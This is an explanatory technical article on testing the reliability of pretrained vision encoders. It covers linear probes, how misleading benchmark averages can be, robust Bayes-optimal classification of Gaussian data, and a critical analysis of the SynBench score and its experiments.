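# Testing whether a pretrained vision model's representations are reliable beyond downstream accuracy

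## Pretrained representations and what accuracy leaves out

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large collection of images, to turn a picture into a list of numbers. Developers use those numbers to build other systems, such as one that sorts chest X-rays or one that labels every pixel of a street scene. Such a model is usually judged by its accuracy on a set of labelled image collections. Some researchers doubt that accuracy is enough. They test models on random noise, plain shapes and rendered three-dimensional scenes, whose content they know completely because they made the images themselves. A failure on such simple inputs may expose a flaw that accuracy misses, or it may matter little because the inputs are so unlike photographs. Much of the subject is about telling these two cases apart.

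### Encoders, representations and probes

An encoder is a network that maps an image to a list of numbers, or vector, called the image's representation. Most current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between patches. The representation of the whole image is usually one summary vector at the last layer, or an average of the patch vectors there. *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos, 2026) uses four common ViT sizes, whose representations range from 192 numbers for "tiny" to 1,024 for "large", with 768 for "base". ViT-B/16 is the base size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and ViT-L/16 is the large size with the same patches.

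Encoders also differ in how they learned. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder build on its approach. Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, learned from images without captions or labels.

A developer can freeze a pretrained encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small component on its output. The alternative, fine-tuning, continues to adjust the encoder's weights for the new task. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), for instance, froze an encoder with seven billion weights and trained about 2.1 million more on top of it to classify chest X-rays.

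The simplest component of this kind is a linear probe. For each class, it multiplies every number in the representation by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It predicts the class with the highest total. In symbols, y = Wx + b, where x is the representation, W the weights, b the constants, and y the totals, one per class.

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers per image. It maps two cat photographs to (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two dog photographs to (0, 2) and (1, 3). A probe needs only one score to separate two classes. If it subtracts the second number from the first, both cats score +2 and both dogs score −2, so labeling positive scores "cat" and negative scores "dog" classifies all four correctly. A new photograph at (2.5, 1) scores +1.5, so the probe labels it a cat.

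Probes used in practice are larger but just as simple. The one in *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) is a single layer that maps the representation to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Training a probe also takes little compute. Because the encoder never changes, researchers can run it once per image, save the vectors and train the probe on them, as in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) and *CanViT* (2026).

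### How encoders are ranked

A downstream task is one to which someone later applies an encoder, and downstream accuracy is accuracy on such tasks, usually measured with a linear probe. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trained a separate probe for each of 27 datasets, including car models, satellite images and handwritten digits, and compared CLIP with 56 other models.

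Newer comparisons use the same design with more kinds of task. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) put linear probes on frozen encoders and found that the leading ones had similar accuracy on ImageNet: 89.3% for Perception Encoder, 89.1% for SigLIP 2 and 88.4% for DINOv3. Their scores differed much more when the probe had to label every pixel. On ADE20k, a scene dataset with 150 categories, the overlap between predicted and true regions (mean intersection over union, where 100 is perfect) was 38.9 for Perception Encoder, 42.7 for SigLIP 2 and 55.9 for DINOv3.

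A pixel-labelling probe reads the patch vectors, not the summary vector, so the two tests measure different outputs of one network. This difference does not explain the whole gap. Siméoni and colleagues also used the summary vector to find particular artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, and Perception Encoder scored 10.6, SigLIP 2 13.9 and DINOv3 55.4.

The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions as a single model trains. The largest DINOv3 model's ImageNet accuracy rose steadily during training, but its segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. A team that tracked only ImageNet accuracy would have kept training and made the patch vectors worse. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with an extra training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint.

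Average accuracy over many datasets can hide large differences on individual ones. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the CLIP paper, compares one architecture trained on two photo collections of equal size. Linear probes gave almost the same average accuracy for both, 65.5% and 66.6%, but scored 31.4% and 50.3% on car models and 47.4% and 35.3% on bird species. The paper tentatively attributes these differences to each collection having more pictures of some subjects than of others.

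### A larger model that wins on average

*What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen et al., 2024) argues against benchmark averages by comparing ViT-L/16 with ViT-B/16. The larger model outperforms the smaller one on 23 of the 27 linear-probe tasks in the CLIP paper. In other studies, it does worse on food segmentation (*A Large-Scale Benchmark for Food Image Segmentation*, 2021), chest X-rays (Okolo, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, 2022) and brain scans (Tummala, Kadry et al., *Classification of Brain Tumor from Magnetic Resonance Imaging Using Vision Transformers Ensembling*, 2022).

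| Test | What the researchers trained | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 classification tasks, mean score | linear probes on a frozen encoder | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| Food segmentation, mean intersection over union | a segmentation network | 45.1 | 44.5 |
| Chest X-rays, mean F1 over four datasets | all weights | 96.06 | 94.04 |
| Brain MRI, accuracy at 224 pixels | all weights | 97.06 | 96.74 |
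| Brain MRI, accuracy at 384 pixels | all weights | 97.72 | 97.55 |

The count of 23 wins makes the gap between the models look more decisive than the scores do. Eleven of the wins are by less than one point, and about two thirds of the larger model's lead in the average comes from three datasets (car models, traffic signs and aircraft). Without those three, their averages would differ by less than half a point.

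The counterexamples also vary in strength. The MRI test set held 613 images, so the gap there is only one or two images, and at 384 pixels ViT-L/16 scored higher on the validation images. In the food study the gap is 0.6 points, whereas changing the decoder (the part that turns patch vectors into a map of regions) shifted ViT-B/16's score by 3.8 points. The X-ray result is the strongest of the three, since ViT-B/16 scored higher on all four datasets, by up to 3.3 points in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

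More important, none of these three studies trained a linear probe on a frozen encoder. Okolo and colleagues and Tummala and colleagues adjusted every weight, so the larger model may have started with an equally good representation and adapted less well to a small medical dataset. The case is therefore weaker evidence about representations than Ko and colleagues suggest. It does support a practical warning that a higher average is a poor guide to which of two encoders will do better on a particular new task.

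Ko and colleagues also distinguish between two causes of a poor score, and this distinction holds despite these doubts. The test data may be biased or unrepresentative, the model may have a real deficiency, or both. Suppose an encoder does badly on a set of X-rays. The labels may be noisy, the images may come from one unusual scanner, or the encoder may discard the faint textures that matter for the diagnosis. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how well the best possible classifier could do on those images, and nobody knows that for real X-rays.

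### Four meanings of "reliable"

"Deficient" also needs a more precise definition, because an encoder can be reliable in one respect and not in another. The most basic requirement is that the encoder's output contains the relevant information. If the encoder maps both a cat photograph and a dog photograph to (1, 1), no component trained on its output, however complex, can tell them apart.

Earlier layers of a network can hold information that the last layer lacks. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of a frozen DINOv2 model (DINOv3's predecessor) and repeated this on 16 datasets. Depending on the dataset, at least one earlier layer's classifier was right on between 18% and 76% of the images that the last layer's classifier got wrong. The higher percentages overstate how much the earlier layers add, because eleven extra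 guesses will sometimes include a correct one by chance, especially when there are few classes. Chance explains much less of the 18% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Information can also be present but hard to read out. Suppose an encoder maps cats to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and dogs to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers separates cats from dogs perfectly, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly. A low linear-probe score therefore does not prove that the encoder lost information. Sometimes a low score comes from the method used to read the representations. CLIP recognised 88.4% of handwritten digits by comparing images with written labels, without any training on such digits. This is worse than the 92.5% that a linear classifier gets from the raw pixels. A linear probe on CLIP's representations reached 99.2%, so the information was easy to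 read out, but comparing images with written labels was a poor way to do it.

A representation should also be stable, so that a small change to the image doesn't move it far enough to flip the answer. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this. Ko and colleagues trained linear probes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then made slight changes to the test images, chosen to reduce accuracy the most. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 98.0% to 57.0% for ViT-L/16. The gap between the two encoders was 3 points on the original images and about 25 points on the altered ones.

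Finally, a readout may fail outside its coverage, the range of conditions in the data used to fit it. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose all the training photographs show animals in daylight. If darkness adds 3 to the second number, the cat at (2.5, 1) moves to (2.5, 4), scores −1.5 and is classified as a dog. The information is still there, and a probe fitted on night photographs as well might find it. Something similar happens with real encoders. Siméoni and colleagues trained probes on ImageNet and applied them unchanged to ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. The encoders Web-DINO and Franca were 1.1 points apart on ImageNet (85.9% and 84.8%) but 15 points apart on ObjectNet (69.7% and 54.5%).

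### What synthetic images add, and what they cost

The ObjectNet result shows that Franca's readout transfers poorly, but it doesn't show why, because viewpoint, background and lighting may all differ from ImageNet at once. In a rendered scene, a researcher can rotate a chair while keeping everything else fixed, then move only the lamp. Properties such as the chair's orientation and the lamp's position are called factors of variation, and changing one at a time lets the researcher trace a failure to a cause.

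Synthetic data can also provide the missing reference point, the best score that any classifier could reach. For two classes of Gaussian noise with known averages and spread, researchers can calculate this score with a formula. Ko and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier that can separate the data with 90% accuracy from the raw input but only 60% from the representation. They conclude that the encoder has an intrinsic deficiency, because biased data cannot explain the drop. However, if a linear probe drops to 60%, the information may be either gone or hard to extract, and further tests are needed to determine which. Researchers can also generate as many images as they need, and an auditor does not have to hold anyone's medical scans.

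Synthetic test images have the drawback of being unlike real ones. Training on photographs does not require an encoder to preserve differences between two kinds of noise, and discarding them may do no harm in use. Ko and colleagues also found that letting neighbouring pixels vary together could change whether ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/16 scored higher. Rendered scenes are closer to photographs, and there is some evidence that what is learned from them transfers. Siméoni and colleagues trained a depth estimator only on synthetic images, on top of a frozen DINOv3, and it gave the best results on nearly every measure across five sets of real images. But they also cite earlier work in which another encoder, SAM, failed to transfer from synthetic to real images, so transfer depends on the encoder and has to be checked each time. The same check applies to label-free metrics, which score the geometry of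 the representations without class labels.

### Why a shared encoder matters

Unlike a flaw in an ordinary image classifier, a flaw in an encoder affects every system that uses its output. Ko and colleagues give this as a main reason to test encoders before anyone builds on them. Di Salvo and colleagues observe that developers increasingly deploy encoders as frozen components. Siméoni and colleagues, for example, built an object detector, a segmentation system and a depth estimator on the same frozen DINOv3, and they promote the computation saved when one pass through the encoder serves several tasks. But sharing an encoder also means that the tasks can fail together. If the detector and the depth estimator both depend on a property that the encoder dropped, checking one against the other gives an engineer less assurance than it seems to.

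Fine-tuning makes a model less dependent on its pretrained representations. Tummala and colleagues found that accuracy on brain scans was a couple of points lower when they froze the early layers than when they trained every weight, so further training can evidently repair some weaknesses. But it can only repair those that affect the model's output on the new data, and a weakness that never shows up in a few thousand scans may well remain.

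Encoders can also pass properties on to other encoders. AM-RADIO was trained to reproduce the outputs of several existing models, including DINOv2. It is much better than SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder at recognising particular landmarks, a task at which DINOv2 excels, and Siméoni and colleagues link this result to its training on DINOv2's outputs. If strengths pass from teacher to student, weaknesses presumably can too, so DINOv2's defects could also affect products that don't use it directly.

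## The best possible classifier on Gaussian data

A short calculation gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier for two classes of Gaussian noise. A second calculation gives the best possible accuracy when an attacker may shift every sample by a limited distance. Ko and colleagues use these two results as the reference for their test of encoders, so interpreting a score on that test depends on the theory behind the results.

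### Two classes of Gaussian noise

A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve. In several dimensions, it has a centre and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In class-conditional Gaussian data, each class has its own Gaussian distribution. The simplest case has two equally common classes with the same Σ, centred at μ and −μ. If the centres lie elsewhere, subtracting their midpoint from every sample puts the data in this form, with μ equal to half the difference between the centres.

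The best classifier picks the class under which a sample x is more probable. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, because the terms quadratic in x cancel. The classifier therefore only has to compute the linear score wᵀx, with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. It chooses the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. This rule is Fisher's linear discriminant, and it has the same form as a linear probe.

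For samples of the first class, the classifier's score has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw, and the classifier is right whenever the score is positive. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(t), where t = wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw) and Φ(t) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of t. This holds for any weights with wᵀμ > 0. For the optimal weights, t = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

Suppose μ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. The optimal weights are (0.25, 4), so the second number, which is less noisy, counts 16 times as much as the first. Here t = √4.25 ≈ 2.06 and the accuracy is 98.0%. The decision boundary, the line on which the score is zero, is 1.06 from each class centre.

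### Allowing for a worst-case shift

Now suppose an attacker can move each sample by up to a distance ε in any direction. Robust accuracy is the share of samples that the classifier still gets right wherever the attacker moves them. The robust Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the highest robust accuracy.

This classifier is harder to find, because whether a sample is safe depends on the classifier's decisions at all nearby points. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three classes on a line, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data. A classifier that never chooses the middle class can have higher robust accuracy than the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy, even though it is wrong at the middle class's centre.

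Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that a linear classifier is optimal for two Gaussian classes. They paired samples from opposite classes that an attacker can move to the same point, since any classifier must get at least one sample in each pair wrong. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restated the result more simply, and their lemmas lead to a short derivation.

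An attacker can limit the accuracy of every classifier by choosing a single vector z, no longer than ε, and subtracting it from every sample of the first class and adding it to every sample of the second. This gives two Gaussian classes centred at μ − z and −(μ − z). The optimal classifier for these shifted classes has accuracy Φ(√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))), and no classifier can do better on them. The attacker does the most damage with the z that minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

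It remains to find a classifier that reaches this limit. The candidate is the ordinary optimum for the shifted classes, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z). The worst an attacker can do to a linear classifier is to push each sample straight towards the boundary, which lowers its score by ε‖w‖. At the minimum, z must point in exactly this direction, because otherwise the attacker could turn it slightly and reduce the expression further. Shifting whole classes by z is therefore already the worst attack on this classifier, and its robust accuracy equals the limit. No other classifier can beat it, including a deep network. (All this assumes that ε is smaller than ‖μ‖. A stronger attacker can move the two classes on top of each other, and then no classifier does better than guessing.)

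In the two-dimensional example, ε ≈ 0.82 gives z = (0.2, 0.8) and weights of (0.2, 0.8). The second number now counts only four times as much as the first.

| | Ordinary optimum | Robust optimum for ε ≈ 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| Distance from class centre to boundary | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Accuracy under the worst shifts of 0.82 | 67.7% | 71.4% |

The robust classifier is about two points less accurate on ordinary data and almost four points more accurate under attack. The second number in each input is precise, but shifting it by 0.82 can cancel most of the difference between the classes, so a classifier that relies almost entirely on that number is easy to fool.

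### When robustness costs accuracy

This exchange does not occur in every task. Bhagoji and colleagues trace it to a mismatch between the shape of the noise and the shape of the set of shifts the attacker can make. In the example, the noise is four times as wide along the first number as along the second, but the attacker can shift the input equally far in every direction. If the two shapes match, one classifier is optimal for every ε.

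Noise with Σ equal to the identity matrix is such a case when we measure shifts by straight-line distance. The vector z then points along μ, so changing ε changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction, and the same boundary is best with or without an attack. If s is the length of μ, the best accuracy is Φ(s) without an attack and Φ(s − ε) with one. For s = 2 and ε = 1, these are 97.7% and 84.1%.

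Dobriban and colleagues proved that unequal class sizes restore the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even when the noise is equal in every direction. In one of their examples, s = 1, ε = 0.5 and the first class makes up 20% of the data. By their formulas, the ordinary optimum is 88.8% accurate without an attack and 79.2% accurate with one. Under attack, it therefore does worse than always choosing the larger class, which is right 80% of the time with or without an attack. The robust optimum moves the boundary towards the smaller class and scores 86.3% without an attack and 81.4% with one.

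How a shift is measured also matters. Dan and colleagues compare two tasks with round noise and s = 6, where ordinary accuracy is almost perfect. In one task the difference between the classes is spread evenly over all d numbers, and in the other it lies entirely in the first number. An attacker who may change every number by up to 6/√d can merge the classes in the evenly spread task, so the best robust accuracy there is 50%. Against the same attacker, the best robust accuracy in the other task stays close to 100% when d is large.

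### Margins and scaled margins

Robust accuracy depends on the chosen ε. The margin doesn't require one, because it is the size of the smallest shift to a sample that changes the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier, the margin of a sample x is its distance to the decision boundary, |wᵀx| / ‖w‖.

Margins from different encoders are not directly comparable, because multiplying every number in a representation by ten makes all margins ten times as large without changing how any sample is classified. Ko and colleagues therefore divide each margin by the distance from the class centre to the boundary. The scaled margin is |wᵀx| / wᵀμ, which equals 1 when a sample is as far from the boundary as its class centre is.

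The average scaled margin of correctly classified samples has a simple formula. For samples of the first class, wᵀx / wᵀμ follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/t. The classifier is right about the samples for which this value is positive. The mean of a bell curve cut off at zero is a standard result, and here it gives

average scaled margin = 1 + φ(t) / (t Φ(t)),

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. Since accuracy is Φ(t), we can recover t from the accuracy, so accuracy alone determines the average scaled margin. Ko and colleagues use this relation as their reference curve. For round noise it gives these values:

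| Half-distance between centres, s | Optimal accuracy | Average scaled margin | Average unscaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.03 | 2.06 |

On Ko and colleagues' raw data, a classifier doesn't have to give up accuracy for robustness because, as they note, all ε-robust classifiers coincide when the noise is round. The two rows describe different tasks, and the easier one has both higher accuracy and a larger actual margin. Ko and colleagues call the curve a robustness-accuracy trade-off because the scaled margin falls as accuracy rises, but that name is misleading for the raw data.

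The scaled margin falls because the average leaves out misclassified samples. If we counted them as negative distances, the average would be exactly 1 in every task. Dropping them raises the average, and it rises more when there are more of them.

A bad classifier can therefore have a better scaled margin than a good one. In the task with s = 2, turning the optimal boundary by 60 degrees lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1% and the average unscaled margin from 2.06 to 1.29, but raises the average scaled margin from 1.03 to 1.29.

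With stretched noise, the same curve can describe a real trade-off between accuracy and margin. In the two-dimensional example, moving from the ordinary to the robust optimum lowers accuracy from 98.0% to 96.1%, but raises the average scaled margin from 1.02 to 1.05 and the unscaled margin from 1.09 to 1.27. This case matters for encoders because round noise in the pixels need not produce round noise in the representations.

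### The SynBench score

*SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) first turned this theory into a test, and the 2024 paper refines it. By default, the test images consist of independent noise in every pixel, and the vector μ has the same value, s/√d, in all d positions. One class is therefore slightly brighter than the other, and the optimal classifier compares an image's average brightness with a cutoff. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so at s = 2 each number's average within a class is only about 0.005 standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes.

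The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a value of s. Ko and colleagues use 50 values from 0.1 to 5, for which the optimal accuracy ranges from 54% to almost 100%.
2. Calculate the optimal accuracy and average scaled margin for the raw images from the formulas above.
3. Generate training and test images for both classes and pass them through the frozen encoder.
4. Estimate the two class centres and the shared covariance from the training representations.
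5. Treat the representations as Gaussian and compute the robust Bayes-optimal classifier for a chosen ε.
6. Apply this classifier to the test representations, and record its accuracy and the average scaled margin of the samples it gets right.
7. Repeat for every s, then compare the results for the representations with those for the raw images.

The comparison uses a margin-accuracy curve. The curve's height at a threshold accuracy a is the sum of the average scaled margins of all tasks with accuracy above a, divided by the total number of tasks. Tasks at or below the threshold count as zero. The SynBench score is the area under this curve for the representations divided by the area for the raw data, usually over thresholds from 70% to 100%. Ko and colleagues read a score close to 1 as a sign of a good encoder.

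The area has a simpler form. A task counts at every threshold from 70% up to its own accuracy, so it contributes its scaled margin multiplied by (accuracy − 0.7), or nothing if its accuracy is below 70%. Suppose that there are only three tasks and that an encoder halves t in each of them, while its representations remain Gaussian:

| s | Raw accuracy | Raw scaled margin | Raw contribution | Encoded accuracy | Encoded scaled margin | Encoded contribution |
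|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.29 | 0.182 | 69.1% | 2.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.03 | 0.285 | 84.1% | 1.29 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.299 | 93.3% | 1.09 | 0.255 |

The contributions add up to 0.766 for the raw data and 0.437 for the representations, so the score is 0.57. The encoder made every task harder, yet its scaled margins are higher in every row. The score falls only because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in margins. If representations were exactly Gaussian, accuracy would determine the scaled margin, and the score would contain no separate information about robustness. Any such information has to come from the ways real representations depart from the Gaussian model.

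In step 5, ε is a distance in representation space, and the published algorithm does not rescale the representations first. The same ε is therefore a weaker attack on an encoder whose outputs have larger values, so comparing two encoders at ε = 0.4 may not test them against equally strong attacks.

The two sides of the ratio also differ because the raw-side formulas use the true centres and covariance, while the classifier on the representation side has to estimate them from a limited sample. Dan and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, this estimation adds an error roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of training samples. For a representation with 768 dimensions and 2,048 training images, that quotient is 0.375, which is not negligible. Consistent with this, the score of ViT-B/16 rises from 0.33 to 0.59 when the training set grows from 2,048 to 32,768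 images.

Estimation would hurt a classifier on raw pixels far more. If its weights were the difference between the two class averages in a sample of 2,048 raw images at s = 2, most of that difference would be noise because there are so many pixels. Its accuracy would be about 68% instead of the optimal 97.7%. So a gap between the reference and an encoder's result doesn't prove that the encoder lost information. A fairer check would increase the sample size until the result stops changing.

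### Why no encoder can beat the optimum

An encoder can make a class easier to learn from few examples, but it cannot raise the best possible accuracy. The encoder and any classifier on its representations together form a classifier on the raw images, so they cannot beat the optimum for raw images. The same is true of robust accuracy, as long as the attacker shifts the raw image. A measured accuracy can slightly exceed the optimum by chance. With 2,048 test images and a true accuracy of 84.1%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points.

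An encoder can easily lower the best achievable accuracy. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) gives the example of a function that replaces x with its absolute value. If two classes have centres at 1 and −1 and equal noise, this function gives them identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than chance.

Discarding information does not always lower the best possible accuracy, however. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing leaves this optimum unchanged if it never gives the same output for two inputs whose more likely classes differ. For example, an encoder that reduced each SynBench image to its average brightness would discard almost all the information in the image and still allow optimal accuracy.

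Reversible processing also leaves the optimum unchanged, so it can be used to build more realistic tests. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) uses normalizing flows, which are reversible networks that turn Gaussian noise into samples resembling a real dataset. The best possible accuracy on these samples is the same as on the original noise, where it can be calculated. The robust optimum does not carry over, because a flow can stretch some distances and shrink others.

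Bhagoji and colleagues used a different method to get a robust reference for real images. They took 2,000 images from each of two classes, found which pairs an attacker could make identical, and calculated the lowest error any classifier could have on those samples. On three image collections, networks trained to resist attacks had higher error than this minimum, and the gap grew with ε. The minimum applies only to the sampled images, though, and the lowest error on all possible images of the two classes may be higher.

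### Margins in pixels and in representations

The limit on accuracy does not apply to the scaled margins in a SynBench score, because the algorithm measures them on representations rather than images. For example, an encoder could output +1 if an image's average brightness is above the optimal cutoff and −1 if it is below. This encoder keeps the optimal accuracy in every task. Every correctly classified sample is at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and the average scaled margin is 1 / (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 1.46 at s = 1, compared with 1.29 for the raw data. On the three tasks in the table above, the encoder's SynBench score would be 1.04, higher than the supposed ideal of 1.

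Yet the encoder is unstable. If an image is barely brighter than the cutoff, dimming it very slightly flips the output from +1 to −1, even though its representation has the same margin as that of the brightest image in the set.

To convert a margin in representation space into one in pixels, we need to know how sensitive the encoder is. Its Lipschitz constant, L, is the smallest number for which the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. A margin of m in representation space guarantees a margin of at least m/L in pixels. With m = 2 and L = 10, for example, no change to the image smaller than 0.2 can alter the classifier's answer. The +1/−1 encoder has no finite L, so its margins in representation space don't guarantee any margin in pixels.

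A useful L is hard to obtain for vision transformers. Their layers mix information between patches through dot-product self-attention, which weights each patch by its similarity to the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) shows that this operation has no finite L over all possible inputs. Restricting the inputs to a bounded range makes L finite, but its size depends on the range. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), describes several bounds on L that hold near a given input and grow with the size of the input and the number of patches. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) argues that such bounds should also account for how attention is distributed over the patches, which earlier bounds ignored.

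Without a bound of this kind, researchers can attack the image and check whether the encoder and classifier together give a different answer. A successful attack proves that the margin in pixels is no larger than the change made to the image, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of a larger margin, because a better attack might succeed.

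## Experiments with Gaussian images

Ko and colleagues ran the SynBench procedure on ten encoders from 2020 and 2021, and the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.66. An encoder may score low because it lost information, because the classifier had too few training images, or because the encoder ignores the overall brightness of an image, which is the only difference between the two classes.

### How faint the signal is

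At the easiest of the 50 difficulty levels, s = 5, the average pixel value differs by about 0.026 between the classes, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so nobody could see the difference. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) approximates the pixel values of ImageNet photographs with a standard deviation of 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise had that contrast, this difference would be about 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. To illustrate the two classes, Ko and colleagues had to use images of 32 by 32 pixels and s = 25.

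The task is still easy for a computer, because averaging cancels out the noise. The average of all 150,528 numbers in an image has a standard deviation of only 0.0026. At s = 5, the classes are ten standard deviations apart, and the optimal classifier makes almost no errors.

A vision transformer has to do this averaging across patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, and their average has a standard deviation of 0.036, which is larger than the class difference. Even at s = 5, a classifier that used the brightness of a single patch would be at most 64% accurate, and a task counts towards the score only if accuracy is above 70%. An encoder can therefore score above zero only if its representation combines weak evidence from many of the 196 patches.

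### Scores of the ten encoders

Four of the encoders are ViTs trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories. All but the one marked "in21k" were then trained further on the standard ImageNet. Four more encoders are ViTs trained without labels using DINO, the 2021 forerunner of DINOv2. The last two are ResNets, which slide small filters across the image instead of cutting it into patches. They were trained with SimCLRv2, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph.

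| Encoder | Score | Score for thresholds above 85% | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy under attack | Score with correlated pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-SimCLRv2 | 0.66 | 0 | 99.8% | 50.1% | 0.24 |
| ResNet101-SimCLRv2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 99.4% | 51.6% | 0.30 |
| ViT-B/16-DINO | 0.55 | 0.38 | 99.3% | 50.4% | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/8-DINO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 98.8% | 49.6% | 0.42 |
| ViT-S/16-DINO | 0.48 | 0.25 | 97.9% | 55.5% | 0.47 |
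| ViT-S/8-DINO | 0.40 | 0.16 | 95.8% | 51.1% | 0.36 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 96.4% | 52.9% | 0.18 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 96.1% | 52.9% | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.20 | 0.01 | 92.1% | 51.3% | 0.07 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.01 | 0 | 76.0% | 50.8% | 0 |

All scores in the table are for ε = 0. At each difficulty level, generating the images took 59 seconds and scoring ViT-B/16 took 37 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so all 50 levels take about 80 minutes. By comparison, a thorough attack on 2,048 CIFAR-10 photographs took 20 hours for the same encoder.

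The encoders rank in almost the same order by score as by the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe on Gaussian images, with only ViT-S/8-DINO out of place. This agrees with the theory, in which the accuracy of a Gaussian representation determines its scaled margin. At ε = 0, the score therefore mostly measures accuracy. It also exaggerates differences in accuracy, since ViT-B/16-in21k scores only 0.20 although a probe on it is 92.1% accurate.

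ResNet50-SimCLRv2 scores highest at the usual threshold of 70% but scores zero when only thresholds above 85% count. The classifier that SynBench fitted to this model's representations therefore almost never exceeded 85% accuracy, whereas an ordinary probe reached 99.8%. Since the representations contained the information, the fit must have failed, probably because there were too few training images. A standard ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers per image, and 2,048 training images are not enough to estimate a covariance matrix of that size reliably.

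### Accuracy under attack

Ko and colleagues also attacked the Gaussian images, changing each image by at most 0.2 in total. Probe accuracy fell to between 49.6% and 55.5% for all ten encoders, and the correlation between score and accuracy under attack was about −0.1.

On the raw images, this attack would barely reduce accuracy. A probe can reach 99.8% only if s is about 2.9 or more, and at s = 2.9 the optimal classifier for raw images is still more than 99% accurate after the worst shift of 0.2. Taken at face value, the results mean that every encoder turned a task that the attack barely affects into one where a probe under attack does little better than guessing. The SynBench score doesn't reflect this because it measures margins between representations, not between images.

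However, the figures are suspiciously uniform. An attack that could flip any answer would push accuracy towards 0%, whereas a probe that gives the same answer to every image gets 50% when the two classes are equally common. One possible cause is that attack software written for photographs usually clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. About half the values in these noise images are below 0, so clipping would change the images far more than the attack itself. The figures therefore don't show how fragile the encoders are, but they also don't support using the score to measure robustness to changes in the image.

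### The effect of more training images

Scores rise when the classifier has more Gaussian images to learn from, but not for every encoder:

| Encoder | 2,048 images | 8,192 images | 32,768 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-SimCLRv2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| ResNet101-SimCLRv2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
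| ViT-B/32 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The encoders are the same in every column, so much of ViT-B/16's low score at 2,048 images came from the small sample. So did much of its lead over ViT-L/16, which shrinks from 0.07 to 0.01 as the sample grows. ViT-L/16 has the longer representation, so a classifier needs more images to fit it equally well. An auditor who used the smallest sample would have concluded that the larger model was clearly worse.

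ViT-B/32's representation is as long as ViT-B/16's, but its score stays near zero even with 16 times as many images. Its encoder has either lost the brightness signal or stored it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

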